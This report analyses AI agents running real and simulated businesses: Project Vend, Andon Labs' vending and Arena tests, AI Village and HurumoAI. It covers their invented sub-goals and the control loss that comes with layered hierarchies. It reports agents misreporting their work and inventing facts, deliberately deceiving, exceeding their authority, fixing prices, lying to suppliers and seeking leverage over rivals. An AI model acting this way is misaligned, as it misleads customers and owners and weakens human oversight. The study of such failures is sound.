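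Some of these errors ended up in published accounts. AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5, gives Opus 40 orders and o3 none, and claims that Gemini never managed to list a product. According to an editor's note in Gemini's own account, *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, the agent had listed its T-shirt five days before the deadline. Tekofsky's review puts the agents' merchandise sales at $200, but the accounts add up to $979 in revenue and $255 in profit. That profit presumably excludes the cost of running the models.

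#### Why Opus won

Opus found Telegraph, a website that publishes articles without requiring an email address, and wrote more than 25 articles there to promote its store. In one, it announced nine orders in an hour. In others, it promoted a "mystery discount" of 38.5 per cent. When o3 went through Opus's checkout, it found no such discount and published an article saying so. Opus then treated o3's article as part of the mystery promotion.

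The summary credits Opus's win to the volume of its articles and an early surge of orders. The accounts partly fit this explanation, since Opus won by getting three times as many orders as its nearest rivals, while earning less on each than Sonnet. But nobody seems to have recorded where the buyers came from, and the other agents barely managed to advertise. Sonnet's emails to influencers bounced because it had guessed at an address, and its advertising campaign never started. o3 had no working store until about a week before the end, and Reddit removed all its posts. Opus may have won just because it had an open store and some publicity that people could see.

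The customers were also unusually forgiving. After the contest, viewers pointed out that most of the T-shirts came in only one size, because the agents hadn't clicked the button for each size they wanted to offer. When Opus tried to fix this, it briefly offered its shirt only in 5XL. One viewer had bought an extra-small shirt that they couldn't wear. Such customers were probably buying a souvenir of the experiment, so the 44 orders are weak evidence of whether the agents could sell to strangers.

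For much of the contest, Gemini acted as if its computer was broken. It published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI", but ignored a reply from the organisers' help desk. On day 100 of the Village, an organiser found that Gemini had been clicking in the wrong places. Tekofsky suggests that Gemini's memory made the problem worse, because it had recorded each failure as a software fault and so already had that explanation in its notes when the next click failed.

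One of these supposed faults was a button that didn't work because Gemini was trying to price a shirt below what Printful charged to make it. Printful's simple rule against this prevented the below-cost sales that had hurt the office shop in Project Vend, even though Gemini never understood the rule.

### Donors and party guests

The Village's first goal was to choose a charity and raise money for it. In 38 days, the agents raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work, including setting up the first donation page, running a Twitter account and sending a press release. People were in the chat throughout, and viewers gave most of the money.

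The agents' next goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. The event took place in Dolores Park, San Francisco, on 18 June 2025, and 23 people came. AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event* reports that the agents made the website, slides and sign-up form, and recruited a human host. But o3, which was in charge of finding a venue, had made up a budget and a phone for itself. By day 20 of the project, the organisers had told the agents to stop looking and choose a park. According to an AI-written summary from AI Digest, free pizzas appeared while the agents were trying to work out how to order some.

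In April 2026, the organisers repeated the fundraiser with newer models and no people in the chat. The agents raised only $510, from 17 donors. AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) attributes the drop mainly to a smaller and less excited audience, and partly to agents no longer being a novelty. The agents also did most of their promotion on websites for other AI agents, which are unlikely to donate. On one such site, ClawPrint, a Claude Opus agent had written 187,270 of the 187,460 comments.

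The two fundraisers suggest that much of the 2025 total depended on people being entertained, and the same seems true of the T-shirt sales. The fundraisers' circumstances were too different to show that the newer agents were worse at raising money.

### How one agent's mistake becomes everyone's

The Village's agents can all read the same chat, but they still duplicate work. In the first fundraiser, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried and failed to set up a donation page while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was setting one up successfully. Several agents also kept their own records of the money raised. If four agents read the same goal and nobody assigns the work, each may start on the same obvious step. ChatDev and MetaGPT avoided this by giving agents fixed roles, but the rest of their workflow was fixed too.

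False information can waste much more time. While the agents were looking for guests for the park event, o3 mentioned a mailing list of 93 people. It did not exist. The claim spread roughly as follows:

1. The other agents read about the list in the chat and agreed to use it, without asking to see it.
2. When they next updated their notes, they recorded the list as a fact.
3. In later sessions, each agent found the list in its own notes and saw the others planning around it. This looked like confirmation from several sources, although all of it came from o3's original message.

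Tekofsky reports that every agent spent more than eight hours searching for the list. The organisers removed o3 from the Village months later because it kept spreading invented information.

Kozobarich adds that repeated summarizing makes such errors hard to correct, because an agent shortening its notes tends to keep its conclusions but leave out its doubts about them.

In October 2025, when the goal was to reduce global poverty, the agents built a web page that checks whether someone qualifies for benefits and offered it to non-profits. The charity Heifer International sent a polite, probably automatic refusal. The agents recorded the reply as evidence that their page was useful and decided to mention it in future emails. By the end, they were telling people that Heifer's teams used the page to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries and had cut their screening time by 90 per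 cent.

AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks, most of which contained false statements. Only dozens arrived, because the agents had made up many of the addresses. The organisers now require agents to get approval before contacting a stranger. This protects the public, but it also lets a person at Sage veto part of an agent's sales work.

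The agents' intentions are harder to establish. The organisers searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning for signs of deliberate deception and found 64 cases (about one in 1,700) in which an agent said it intended to make something up and then did so. Agents made many other false claims, including self-serving ones, without stating any intention to deceive. An owner who monitored an agent's reasoning only for plans to lie would therefore miss most of its false statements to customers and suppliers.

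Good records don't always help agents establish the facts. In a game where some agents were secretly saboteurs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally announced in the chat that it was one of them, then denied having said so. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the message with its time stamp, but Sonnet kept denying it. Other agents couldn't find the message and began to doubt the evidence, and the agent that had first noticed the confession apologised. Another time, the agents spent a day looking for a document they had imagined. When people told them it did not exist, they took the correction as an attempt to mislead them. Their logs showed a long search, but this was not evidence that the document existed.

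#### Documents instead of sales

Tekofsky reports in *Season 1 Recap* that during the first fundraiser, agents spent so much time writing progress trackers and reports that the organisers had to urge them to do something else. In a more extreme case, the agents praised and expanded on one another's ideas until, within five minutes, a suggestion for a scavenger hunt had become a "Global Data Mosaic" with buried time capsules, environmental sensors and events across 24 time zones. By then, o3 was drawing a flowchart for it. The agents later spent two days unable to share a working link to the project's form.

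Each addition made some sense given the one before it. A global hunt needs locations, and a dashboard can easily seem necessary once there is a list of them. The agents' messages also grew more enthusiastic as they replied to each other, as those between Claudius and Seymour Cash did at night. Kozobarich thinks agents measure progress by what they have produced because they lack a reliable sign that they have finished.

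This can't be the whole explanation, because the merchandise contest had a clear measure of success and two of the agents didn't look at it. Writing documents is also easier than finding customers. An agent can always complete another report, while an attempt to find a customer may end in a bounced email or a suspended account. In the 2026 fundraiser, the agents worried that people wouldn't trust a campaign run by AI, so they built ways for donors to verify it. According to Kozobarich, they put more effort into these checks than into reaching potential donors. However, rules against contacting strangers left them fewer useful things to do.

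### Newer models in the Village

Tekofsky's review reports large improvements in the agents during 2025. o3 often left its assigned goal to work on spreadsheets or nonexistent resources such as a budget, while GPT-5.2 did neither. Gemini 3 Pro kept going after setbacks that would have led Gemini 2.5 Pro to give up, though it once emptied an inbox by archiving every email. Claude Opus 4.5 worked about twice as fast as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It completed 15 chess matches and 18 exhibits for an online museum, while Sonnet completed eight of each.

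The review also says these comparisons are uncertain because the Village has usually had one copy of each model, with one set of memories, so it is hard to separate the model's tendencies from the effects of its history. Weak agents can also hold back strong ones. In a few trials, the organisers gave a Village goal to a single agent, which was typically about as effective as the whole group, and later tests of coding teams agree with this result.

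The scaffold probably explains less. The organisers ran a second copy of Opus 4.5 in software based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and noticed no major difference between the two copies over four months.

#### Four months of selling fox T-shirts

From July to November 2026, the organisers gave each agent its own goal and let it decide how to deal with the others. Claude Fable 5's goal was to maximise profit from a merchandise store. It built its shop around the image of a fox curled into the shape of a comma, and made its first sale within 90 minutes. It expanded to around fifty products and wrote about eighty fables to go with the designs.

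AI Digest's *Claude Fable 5* reports roughly 20 orders and $360 in profit. That is $18 an order, more than three times Opus 4's profit per order in 2025. But the season ran for 742 hours, so Fable 5 earned about 50 cents an hour, compared with about $4 for Opus 4. A smaller audience could explain much of the difference. The Fable 5 figures come from an AI-written summary, as did those for the 2025 contest, whose summary got the order counts wrong.

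In August, an organiser asked every agent to check whether its work was serving its goal. Fable 5 concluded that it had been "optimizing for craft and goodwill, not conversion" (sales). Most of its buyers were people it had written to by name, which probably made them loyal but is a slow way to find customers. It also spent time drawing icons for other agents and passing on messages for a viewer who couldn't post in the chat. Unlike most of the 2025 agents, it could do the individual tasks well, but it chose tasks that didn't sell much.

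Some division of labour developed during the season. The organisers made Claude Opus 4.8 responsible for helping the other agents reach their goals, and it built them a shared website and published another agent's fiction. Fable 5 had no such authority, but other agents agreed to 91 per cent of its 127 requests and carried out 89 per cent. This compliance makes delegation easy, but it may come from the same agreeableness that led the 2025 agents to accept o3's mailing list.

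Electing a leader didn't necessarily help. In January 2026 the agents elected DeepSeek-V3.2 to choose the week's goal, after a three-way tie and a runoff. The agents then spent three days fixing a text game, and each fix introduced new faults, according to AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week’s goal!*.

#### Agents that check one another

The agents of 2026 were better at catching false claims. AI Digest's *Each agent* (2026) describes how DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed to have posted seven comments for software maintainers on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Opus 4.8 checked and found that none had appeared. A tool had failed without giving an error, and DeepSeek had invented the results. It had scored its own progress at 98.2 and lowered this to about 30 after the correction, but it continued to make things up for the rest of the season.

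The checks worked best when they differed from the original work. Claude Opus 5 spent much of the season disproving mathematical conjectures and published programs that others could use to confirm its results. Two agents that read the code found two defects that four agents had missed when they ran it. Rerunning a faulty program usually repeats the fault. Seymour Cash was a poor supervisor for much the same reason, because it was overseeing a copy of itself.

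### HurumoAI: a start-up with one person

Ratliff founded HurumoAI in the summer of 2025 and documented it in *Wired* and in the second season of his podcast, *Shell Game*. Marketplace's *What happens when all your coworkers are AI?* (2025) presents the company as a test of OpenAI head Sam Altman's speculation that one person with many agents could soon build a billion-dollar company.

Ratliff was the only human. His two co-founders, including the chief executive, Kyle Law, were agents. Another agent, Ash Roy, was chief technology officer and chief product officer. HurumoAI had fixed job titles, as ChatDev did, but no fixed order of work. According to a summary of an episode of the podcast Practical AI, Ratliff created the agents on Lindy, a commercial platform for AI assistants, and the company received more than 300 applications when it advertised for an intern on LinkedIn.

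The agents designed a logo, built a website and eventually released a product called Sloth Surf, which sent an agent to waste time on the internet for the user and bring back a summary. The release was an achievement for such a company, although it doesn't show that anyone would pay for the product.

Briefly's *All of My Employees Are AI Agents, and So Are My Executives* quotes the opening of Ratliff's *Wired* article, in which Ash calls unexpectedly during lunch while the company is preparing its product for testing. Ash gave a confident progress report, but the work it described, including a round of user testing, had not taken place. Kyle also claimed to have attended Stanford.

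Memory can turn an invention like this into a lasting belief. Ratliff's interview on another podcast, Clearer Thinking, raises the problem of "false selves" that an agent can create when its memory is a growing log. If Kyle mentions a Stanford degree on one call and the software logs the conversation, Kyle will read about the degree before the next call. It took a group of agents in the Village to turn o3's mailing list into an accepted fact, but a single agent can do this with its own notes.

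Ratliff also had trouble getting the agents to start and stop. They did little unless something prompted them, such as a message or a scheduled event. Once they were talking to one another, each reply prompted the next. After he mentioned a company offsite in passing, they kept planning it until they had used up the credits that paid for their work. A cap on the number of rounds, like ChatDev's, would have limited the spending, but someone still has to decide how long a useful conversation should be.

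*A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, May 2026) describes HurumoAI as an experiment to evaluate what agents can and can't do. The experiment is less useful as a test of Altman's prediction because Ratliff was also making a podcast, and failures such as an agent inventing a round of user testing are more useful to a podcast than to a software company.

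## The sub-goals the agents set for themselves

Some of the agents' sub-goals were strange. Useful points of comparison are who proposed each one, whether it served the objective, how long it lasted and who stopped it. The sub-goals fall roughly into five groups. Some were useful refinements of the business. Others were proxies for profit that the agent kept pursuing after they had stopped leading to it. Agents also adopted their customers' aims, claimed authority they did not have, and tried to make money by means their owners would probably reject. Several episodes fit more than one group.

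An aim that a customer suggested still counts as a sub-goal, because customers don't own the business and the agent could have refused.

### Pre-orders and metal cubes

In the first phase of Project Vend, Claudius mostly waited for Anthropic's employees to ask for a product and then decided whether to stock it. One employee suggested relying on pre-orders for specialised items instead. Claudius named this the "Custom Concierge" service and announced it on Slack.

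Pre-orders suit a shop with one small fridge, since the shop buys only what somebody has already asked for. Anthropic lists the pre-order service among the things Claudius did fairly well, but gives no sales figures and doesn't say how long the service ran. Claudius itself seems to have contributed only the name and the announcement.

The move into metals began with the joke request for a tungsten cube. Claudius came to describe the orders that followed as "specialty metal items", as if they were a product line. Selling them was a reasonable aim, since the instructions were to offer popular products and the cubes were popular. The losses came from Claudius's pricing. Clothius, the merchandise agent, later made a profit on some types of cube, so a loss doesn't show that an agent chose a bad aim.

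### Happy Hour

The clearest example of a proxy comes from a vending machine agent running Claude Sonnet 4. To increase sales, it launched a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1, including expensive special orders. Andon Labs, which ran the machine, doesn't say whether a customer suggested this. But a customer had asked the agent to include scores out of ten for trust and business in every message.

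A customer whom Andon Labs calls Adam asked whether a Tesla Cybertruck was on the menu. The agent said yes and added one to his order for $1, along with three tungsten cubes for $3 and a $10 bundle. It scored the exchange 8 for trust and 6 for business.

Another customer, Mark, found nothing in stock that he wanted and asked to buy credit for later. The agent offered him $50 of credit for $1. Ben then offered $1,000 for a thousand of those credits. At first the agent took this as an ordinary prepayment, $1,000 of credit for $1,000. Ben told it to do the maths correctly, and it agreed to $50,000 of credit, calling the deal an "incredible business investment" and giving it full marks on both scores. It then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying, deducted another $13 for his Happy Hour orders, and told him he had $48,987 left.

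Happy Hour ended after someone asked the agent whether the promotion was financially viable. The agent sent Andon Labs an urgent alert asking for guidance, estimating that the goods it had promised would cost about $493,345, against revenue of $40. It then cancelled orders from the promotion, and the business did not actually lose the estimated amount.

Even in the alert, the agent listed customer loyalty and trust first among its results, citing ratings of 9 and 10 that it had written itself. It also counted Ben's $1,000 as a major injection of cash, although it had agreed to take the payment in credit. Andon Labs says the agent seemed far more focused on the scores than on profit, which is a fair inference from its messages. Because the agent awarded the scores itself, it could raise them by agreeing to whatever a customer asked, even if no money came in.

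Agents also pursue proxies in simulations that have no people to please. Andon Labs reports that Claude Opus 4.8 priced a Coke well above its rivals in Vending-Bench Arena and refused to lower the price when sales stopped. In its reasoning, the model cited "premium positioning", which earns nothing without sales. The same model rewrote one strategy document about 100 times per run and accumulated a dozen overlapping notes, some with names that differed only in capitalization.

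### Aims taken over from customers

A customer pretending to have $1 million to spend asked one of Andon Labs' vending agents to find new algorithms for processing language. The agent drafted an email to a programme at MIT's computer science laboratory. In the email, the agent described its employer, Vendings and Stuff, as a business services company that was "developing an algorithm sourcing service", asked about licensing terms and said it was ready to move quickly. A human reviewer stopped the email.

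Andon Labs considers this clearly out of scope for a small vending business and a sign that agents poorly understand their place in the world. But the aim was less absurd than it sounds, because a 2 per cent commission on a real $1 million order would have been $20,000, more than the total sales of all seven of the company's machines. The agent's mistakes were believing in the budget without checking and offering MIT a partnership with a service that existed only because a customer had asked for it.

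Another customer suggested stocking gym membership cards. The operations agent replied that it was starting immediately, forecast at least $500 a month with "zero risk" and promised a proposal within two hours. It made the forecast before doing the research. The chief executive agent then described the $500 a month as an "empire transformation".

Anthropic reports that its employees tried to buy gold bars from Claudius below the market price and persuaded it to end all its messages with a particular emoji or phrase. A sign-off is harmless, but the Happy Hour scores also began as something a customer asked an agent to add to its messages. Because the agent repeats the score in every message, the score stays in the text it reads before writing the next one, while an ordinary request soon drops out. This may be how a customer's request became something like an objective.

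### A board and a security officer

In the second phase of Project Vend, a member of Anthropic's education team told Claudius that several people had taken items from the fridge without paying. Claudius first asked which items were missing so it could message the thieves and demand payment, although it had no way to find out who they were. It then asked the employee to become its security officer and began negotiating an hourly wage.

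The offer was $10 an hour. Another employee pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone and that the wage was well below California's legal minimum. Claudius backed down, adding that the job would have needed the chief executive's approval anyway.

Preventing theft helps profit, but hiring a guard could easily have cost more than the missing snacks. The fridge had no lock, and fitting one would have been a more obvious first step.

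In another case, an agent created its own board of directors and appointed a trusted customer as chairman. Andon Labs mentions this in one sentence, without naming the model or saying what the board did. It treats the episode as an example of eagerness to please. That seems right, because making a customer chairman gives influence to someone who benefits from low prices, even though creating a board sounds like a claim to more power. Claudius did much the same when it announced that an employee had been elected chief executive.

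Other agents overstepped without anyone persuading them to. One agent in TheAgentCompany renamed a user, and one in Vending-Bench declared its business closed. Both were trying to get around a problem they had misunderstood or could not solve.

### Profit by means the owner would reject

The price agreements and invented supplier quotes in the Vending-Bench simulations are a different kind of problem, because the agents were still pursuing profit but used methods that a real owner would probably forbid. These methods don't always work. Andon Labs reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing in five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and that it finished behind both.

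Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it. The company speculates that the model avoids what is easy to detect more than what is seriously harmful, since tacit price-fixing and soft lies are harder to spot than outright fraud. Alternatively, its training may have covered fraud more directly than bluffing a wholesaler.

### Who started them and who stopped them

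| Group | Aim | Who proposed it | Did it serve profit? | How long it lasted | Who stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement | Custom Concierge pre-orders | An employee | Probably | Not reported | Nobody, as far as is known |
| Refinement | Specialty metals | An employee, as a joke | Not at first, later in part | Months | Nobody |
| Proxy | Happy Hour | Apparently the agent | No | Not reported | The agent, after a question about viability and guidance from Andon Labs |
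| Proxy | "Premium positioning" | The agent | No | Beyond the point when sales stopped | Nobody, as far as is known |
| Customer's aim | Licensing algorithms from MIT | A customer | Only if the budget had been real | One unsent email | A human reviewer |
| Customer's aim | Onion contract | A customer | Doubtful | Until an employee cited the law | The manager agent, once told |
| Claimed authority | Board with a customer as chairman | Apparently the agent | Unknown | Not reported | Not reported |
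| Claimed authority | Security officer | The agent | Doubtful | One conversation | Another employee |
| Rejected means | Price agreements in simulations | Usually the agents | Sometimes | Until an agent broke them or the game ended | Often a rival's price cut |

In the real shops, every bad aim in the table that is known to have ended did so after a person stepped in. Two better aims, Claudius's plan to abolish discount codes and Luna's attendance policy at Andon Market, lapsed without anyone overruling them. Both required the agent to disappoint people, whereas every customer who wrote in during Happy Hour gave the agent a reason to continue.

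The pattern may partly reflect which cases get published. A silly aim that an agent invents and drops a day later is unlikely to be reported. Andon Labs says in a post announcing its findings, *AI misbehaviour in the wild from Andon Labs Safety Report* (2025), that it will periodically share "alarming incidents". Sharing them is useful for safety, but it can't show what proportion of invented aims are alarming.

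Customers also gave the agents many of their ideas. Andon Labs says that people at each site usually tried to trick the agent several times a day, and acknowledges that this may make the tests less realistic. In its newer test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models think of their own businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world. Eight of the ventures, including Same Day Funeral Programs and Translated by Tomorrow, had made 11 sales between them, and all eight were losing money, for a total loss of $1,142. New businesses often lose money, so the losses are weak evidence about the quality of the ideas, but the test does show that models can come up with a business without a customer's suggestion.

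It is also hard to know what an agent was aiming at. Researchers infer aims from messages, notes and written reasoning. Andon Labs has to instruct its reasoning models to summarize their thinking, because some would otherwise produce only requests to use tools. An agent may leave its main reason out of such a summary, or add a better reason afterwards. For example, "customer loyalty" could have been the purpose of Happy Hour or an excuse for it.

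None of the organisations running these businesses seems to have published a count of the aims their agents invented. The closest source is *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026), which catalogues 44 cases from various settings in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. It scores each case for deception and for overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and 25 cases involve both. The catalogue would exclude the Custom Concierge, which went against nobody's wishes, and probably Happy Hour, because the agent seems to have thought it was doing well. It also can't show how often such incidents occur, since it doesn't cover the many runs in which nothing went wrong.

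### Why these aims?

Anthropic suspected that training models to be helpful had made them too eager to please. This explanation fits the office shops well, where most of the errors favoured whoever was talking to the agent, and the agent often praised customers while giving away stock. It fits the competitive simulations much less well, because agents there lied to suppliers and ignored requests for refunds, which an agent trying mainly to please people would have paid.

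Andon Labs found that telling an agent to remember profit, and to think about whether its plan was feasible, could offset the effect of constant customer requests. This doesn't clearly show why the reminders helped, because an agent that had lost sight of profit would improve after one, and so would an agent that was eager to please the person giving it. A better test would have the software insert reminders at random times, and would compare the decisions that followed with those made without a reminder.

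The company already has something similar, a scheduled daily message that prompts each agent to reflect on its goals and actions. If that message was in place during Happy Hour, it did not prevent the promotion, whereas a pointed question about the promotion's finances soon led to its end. An agent that believes it is building loyalty can reflect on its goals without seeing a problem, but this is harder when someone asks what the goods will cost.

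#### Forgetting

Memory loss explains how long agents' aims last better than it explains which aims they choose. The clearest case is Luna's attendance policy. News Anyway reports that Luna had lost track of the policy until Andon Labs prompted it to look. Forgetting could also explain why Claudius's discount codes returned, although new requests from customers would have had the same result.

The Happy Hour offer is hard to explain by forgetting. The agent quoted $50 of credit for $1, and when Ben corrected it, it multiplied both numbers by a thousand without error. It also knew that a business could go bankrupt, since it warned of this in its alert. It had most of what it needed to see that the offer was bad.

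After Anthropic forced Claudius to check prices, its quotes became more realistic, which suggests that part of the problem had been answering without the facts. If eagerness to please had been the only problem, Claudius could have looked up the cost and still offered a price below it. But the checks did not remove that eagerness. Anthropic also says that employees who set out to exploit Claudius could still do so easily, even as it improved with customers acting in good faith.

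#### Sounding like a business

Language models learn from a lot of writing about companies, most of them larger than these shops. An agent asked to act as an owner may therefore create things that owners have in such writing, such as a board, a security officer or a business development department. This would explain why the aims were often too big for the shop. It would also explain Opus 4.8's "premium positioning", a phrase that suits a marketing plan but didn't help a machine that had stopped selling Coke.

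Some evidence for imitation comes from the grandiose messages agents sent each other, of which the gym membership exchange is typical. No customer had asked for grand plans, but the two agents were agreeing with each other, so eagerness to please could also have contributed. Nobody seems to have tested imitation directly. One test would be to tell one agent that it owns a company and another that it looks after a fridge, and give both the same tools and the same permission to sell what they like. If only the first appointed a board, the wording would be a likely cause.

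#### Following the prompt too literally

The agents' instructions may explain the metal cubes, since the prompt called for popular products, but Andon Labs' agents gave out discounts even when their instructions explicitly prohibited it.

The literal reading is stronger in Vending-Bench Arena. The system prompt, quoted in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, instructs each agent to maximise its profits relative to its competitors'. It states that after a year "only the most profitable agents will be allowed to continue operating" and that the rest will be shut down. Under that instruction, reducing a rival's profit by a dollar is worth as much as earning one, so each agent, unlike Claudius, has a reason to harm its competitors.

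Yet models given the same instructions behaved differently. An early version of Mythos Preview was substantially more aggressive than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the same contest. In the later games with Fable 5, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to fix prices but never proposed it, while GPT-5.5 refused every invitation. Andon Labs found that Fable 5 emailed its rivals far more often than Opus 4.8 and, even after adjusting for that, wrote about coordinating at more than twice the rate.

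These differences must come largely from the models, and training is the most obvious possible cause. *Andon Labs lance Pion* (2026), a French article about the company's new platform for agent-run businesses, reports that Anthropic took the Arena findings into account when adjusting the training of Opus 4.8, which then deceived less. If so, this is the closest anyone has come to testing the explanation by changing a model's training. But Opus 4.8 also differed from its predecessors in other ways, which may account for some of the improvement, and Fable 5 was lying to suppliers again soon afterwards.

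Eagerness to please is still the best single explanation for how the agents behaved in the office shops, and it cost the shops more money because the agents lacked relevant facts. In the competitive simulations, the prompt gave the models a reason to be ruthless, and they differed in how far they acted on it. Andon Labs has not published the same contest with a milder prompt, so how much the prompt added to the ruthlessness is unknown.

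### Did the agents seek power?

A growing business gains some power as it acquires more customers, money and influence over suppliers. In its safety report of August 2025, Andon Labs said that its vending agents sought as much power as one would expect of a growing business, and never more. They often tried to enter new markets and win customers. None tried to collect sensitive information about customers. Although the agents talked of empires, none overruled a superior or resisted being shut down.

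Later simulations complicate this finding. Anthropic reports that the early version of Mythos Preview turned a competitor into a wholesale customer that depended on it for stock, then threatened to cut off the supply to dictate the competitor's prices. Andon Labs describes Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 as power-seeking too. It found no such behaviour in Opus 4.8, but Fable 5 planned to lock a rival into "a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain".

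The Mythos agent did more than expand a business. It used a competitor's dependence on it to take over one of the competitor's main decisions. Selling stock to a rival is ordinary trade, and human wholesalers sometimes pressure shops that undercut an agreed price, but the August 2025 report describes no agent taking control of a competitor's decisions in this way.

The change may have as much to do with the setting as with the models. The agents running the office machines had no competing agents to control, and nobody had told them that only the most profitable would survive. The later agents were trying to control rivals inside a game, which is different from resisting their owners, and none of these results shows an agent refusing to be shut down. The 2025 finding therefore still holds for the six models and seven machines it covered, but it is a poor basis for predicting how newer models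 would behave in a real market with competitors.

Even the Mythos result needs some caution, because Andon Labs tested only an earlier version of the model. Anthropic says it regrets being unable to provide the final version. Based on its other tests, it expected that version to behave at least modestly better, but most of those tests did not combine several agents with long runs, the conditions under which the threat appeared.

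## What small businesses can and cannot show about large ones

A failure in a small shop shows that a particular model and scaffold can fail in that way, but not how often they would or whether a newer model would do the same. The weekly profits at Anthropic's office shop show that an agent can sell snacks and merchandise to office workers while people check its purchases. They are only weak evidence that an agent could run a company with many layers of management, branches that compete for the same budget, contracts that last for years and legal duties to thousands of employees.

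How far a failure carries over to larger firms depends on its cause. An agent that trusts forged documents is a risk in a firm of any size, because large firms receive forged invoices too, but there is less risk of an agent buying 3,000 gloves because it can't see the stockroom if the company's software counts the stock.

### Weaknesses in the evidence from real shops

Each real shop gives researchers only one run. In the first Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a good profit on average but lost money in its worst run, so a single run could have made it look either profitable or unprofitable. Even several successes can mislead, because an agent that fails in 30 per cent of attempts would still succeed five times in a row about 17 per cent of the time.

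None of the experiments with real shops included a second shop run by a person with the same budget and customers, so nobody knows whether a human manager would have lost less money at Andon Market.

The accounts also leave out much of the human support. According to the news site Observer, Luna estimated the store's monthly operating costs at about $14,300 and its revenue at $6,000 to $8,000. The revenue estimate looks too high, because the store took in only about $20,000 in its first five months, or about $4,000 a month. The cost estimate may be too low, since nobody seems to have published a figure for the cost of the time Andon Labs' staff spend on the store. If one engineer spent five hours a week on it at $80 an hour, that would add about $1,700 a month, more than 40 per cent of average sales.

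Many customers came to test the agent or to look at it. Anthropic's employees and the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporters pushed for bad deals, which made the agents look worse than they might have with ordinary customers. Curiosity probably helped the café in Stockholm, but a chain of ordinary cafés couldn't count on it. AP reports that many customers found it amusing to visit a business run by AI, and they could pick up a telephone and ask the agent questions. According to Observer, one person offered to prepay for 300 coffees to give away. At 35 kronor a cup, that order would have been worth 10,500 kronor, slightly more than the café's sales in its first week.

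Andon Labs also changes models during the experiment. Backlund told Observer that he hopes to keep Luna running for the whole three-year lease and to try new models as they come out. This is a sensible way to run a shop, but a profit in the third year would be the result of several models' work, with each new model inheriting the notes, suppliers and mistakes of the one before.

The companies reporting the results also have an interest in them. Backlund said that focusing on failures hides how capable the agents are, "and that's what we want to show". Petersson has described the company's vision as automating "every part of the organization". An audit by an outsider with access to the accounts and the full logs would be much more convincing than the companies' own reports.

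### How intentions get lost between layers

Better-run trials would still leave the problem of size. The economist Oliver Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, argued that firms can't grow indefinitely because bosses gradually lose control of what happens below them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, quote his argument at length. Williamson defined control as the share of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out, and called this share *a*. If every handover from one level to the next has the same *a*, then:

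**Share of intentions carried out = a^(number of handovers)**

A firm with *n* levels has *n* − 1 handovers between the top and the bottom. If each handover preserves 90 per cent of the intent passed to it, three handovers preserve 73 per cent of what the person at the top intended, and six preserve 53 per cent.

This loss can happen even when staff are hardworking and honest. Williamson drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people passed on a text or copied a drawing one after another. After 18 people had each copied the previous person's drawing, an owl had become a recognisable cat. Information going up the firm becomes distorted in the same way, so the boss also gives orders based on a less accurate picture of the business.

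The loss limits how large a firm can profitably become. If each manager has five subordinates, an extra level gives the firm five times as many workers and raises the wage bill about fivefold, but with *a* at 0.9 useful output grows only 4.5 times. Suppose a firm earns $2, after other costs, for each dollar it pays in wages. One extra level reduces this to $1.80, and each further level cuts it by another 10%. By the seventh extra level, the firm earns only 96 cents per dollar of wages and loses money.

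Small differences in *a* matter a lot in a firm with many levels. *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, Canbäck's summary of his 2002 thesis, reports that no American business at the time of his research had more than ten levels, or nine handovers.

| Value of *a* | One handover | Three | Six | Nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99% | 97% | 94% | 91% |
| 0.97 | 97% | 91% | 83% | 76% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 73% | 53% | 39% |
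| 0.80 | 80% | 51% | 26% | 13% |

Large firms do function, so either *a* is close to 1 or they repair some of the losses. Other economists have argued for the second possibility. Calvo and Wellisz argued in 1978 that control loss doesn't limit a firm's size if employees can't tell when someone is checking their work. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn disagree, saying that this argument requires bold extra assumptions and that Camacho and White refuted it mathematically in 1981.

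Agents could avoid some of the loss that Bartlett found. Software can attach the owner's original instructions, word for word, to every order and log every message for later checks. But an agent can still misread the instructions, and long ones take up space in the context window.

### Why these experiments can't supply the missing number

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to chains of agents. If each handover loses 3 per cent of the owner's intent, five handovers lose about 14 per cent and ten lose about 26 per cent. The 3 per cent is an illustrative assumption. An estimate for a real company would need a measured value, and the experiments with small businesses don't provide one.

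The businesses in these experiments have at most two or three layers, such as a manager agent, a shopkeeper agent and the person who places the orders. An *a* of 0.99 and an *a* of 0.97 look almost the same over one handover but lead to very different results over nine. These businesses also have too few layers to show whether *a* stays constant further down a larger hierarchy. Their owners stated few of their intentions, too. When the instruction is to make a profit, there is no list of intentions to check against what happened in the shop. A benchmark with checkpoints, like TheAgentCompany's, could measure *a* by passing each task through several agents before one of them carried it out.

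Agents that share a model also tend to make the same mistakes, as Seymour Cash and the shopkeeper it supervised seem to have done. Using models from different companies may help less than hoped. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation was 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together. Among human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

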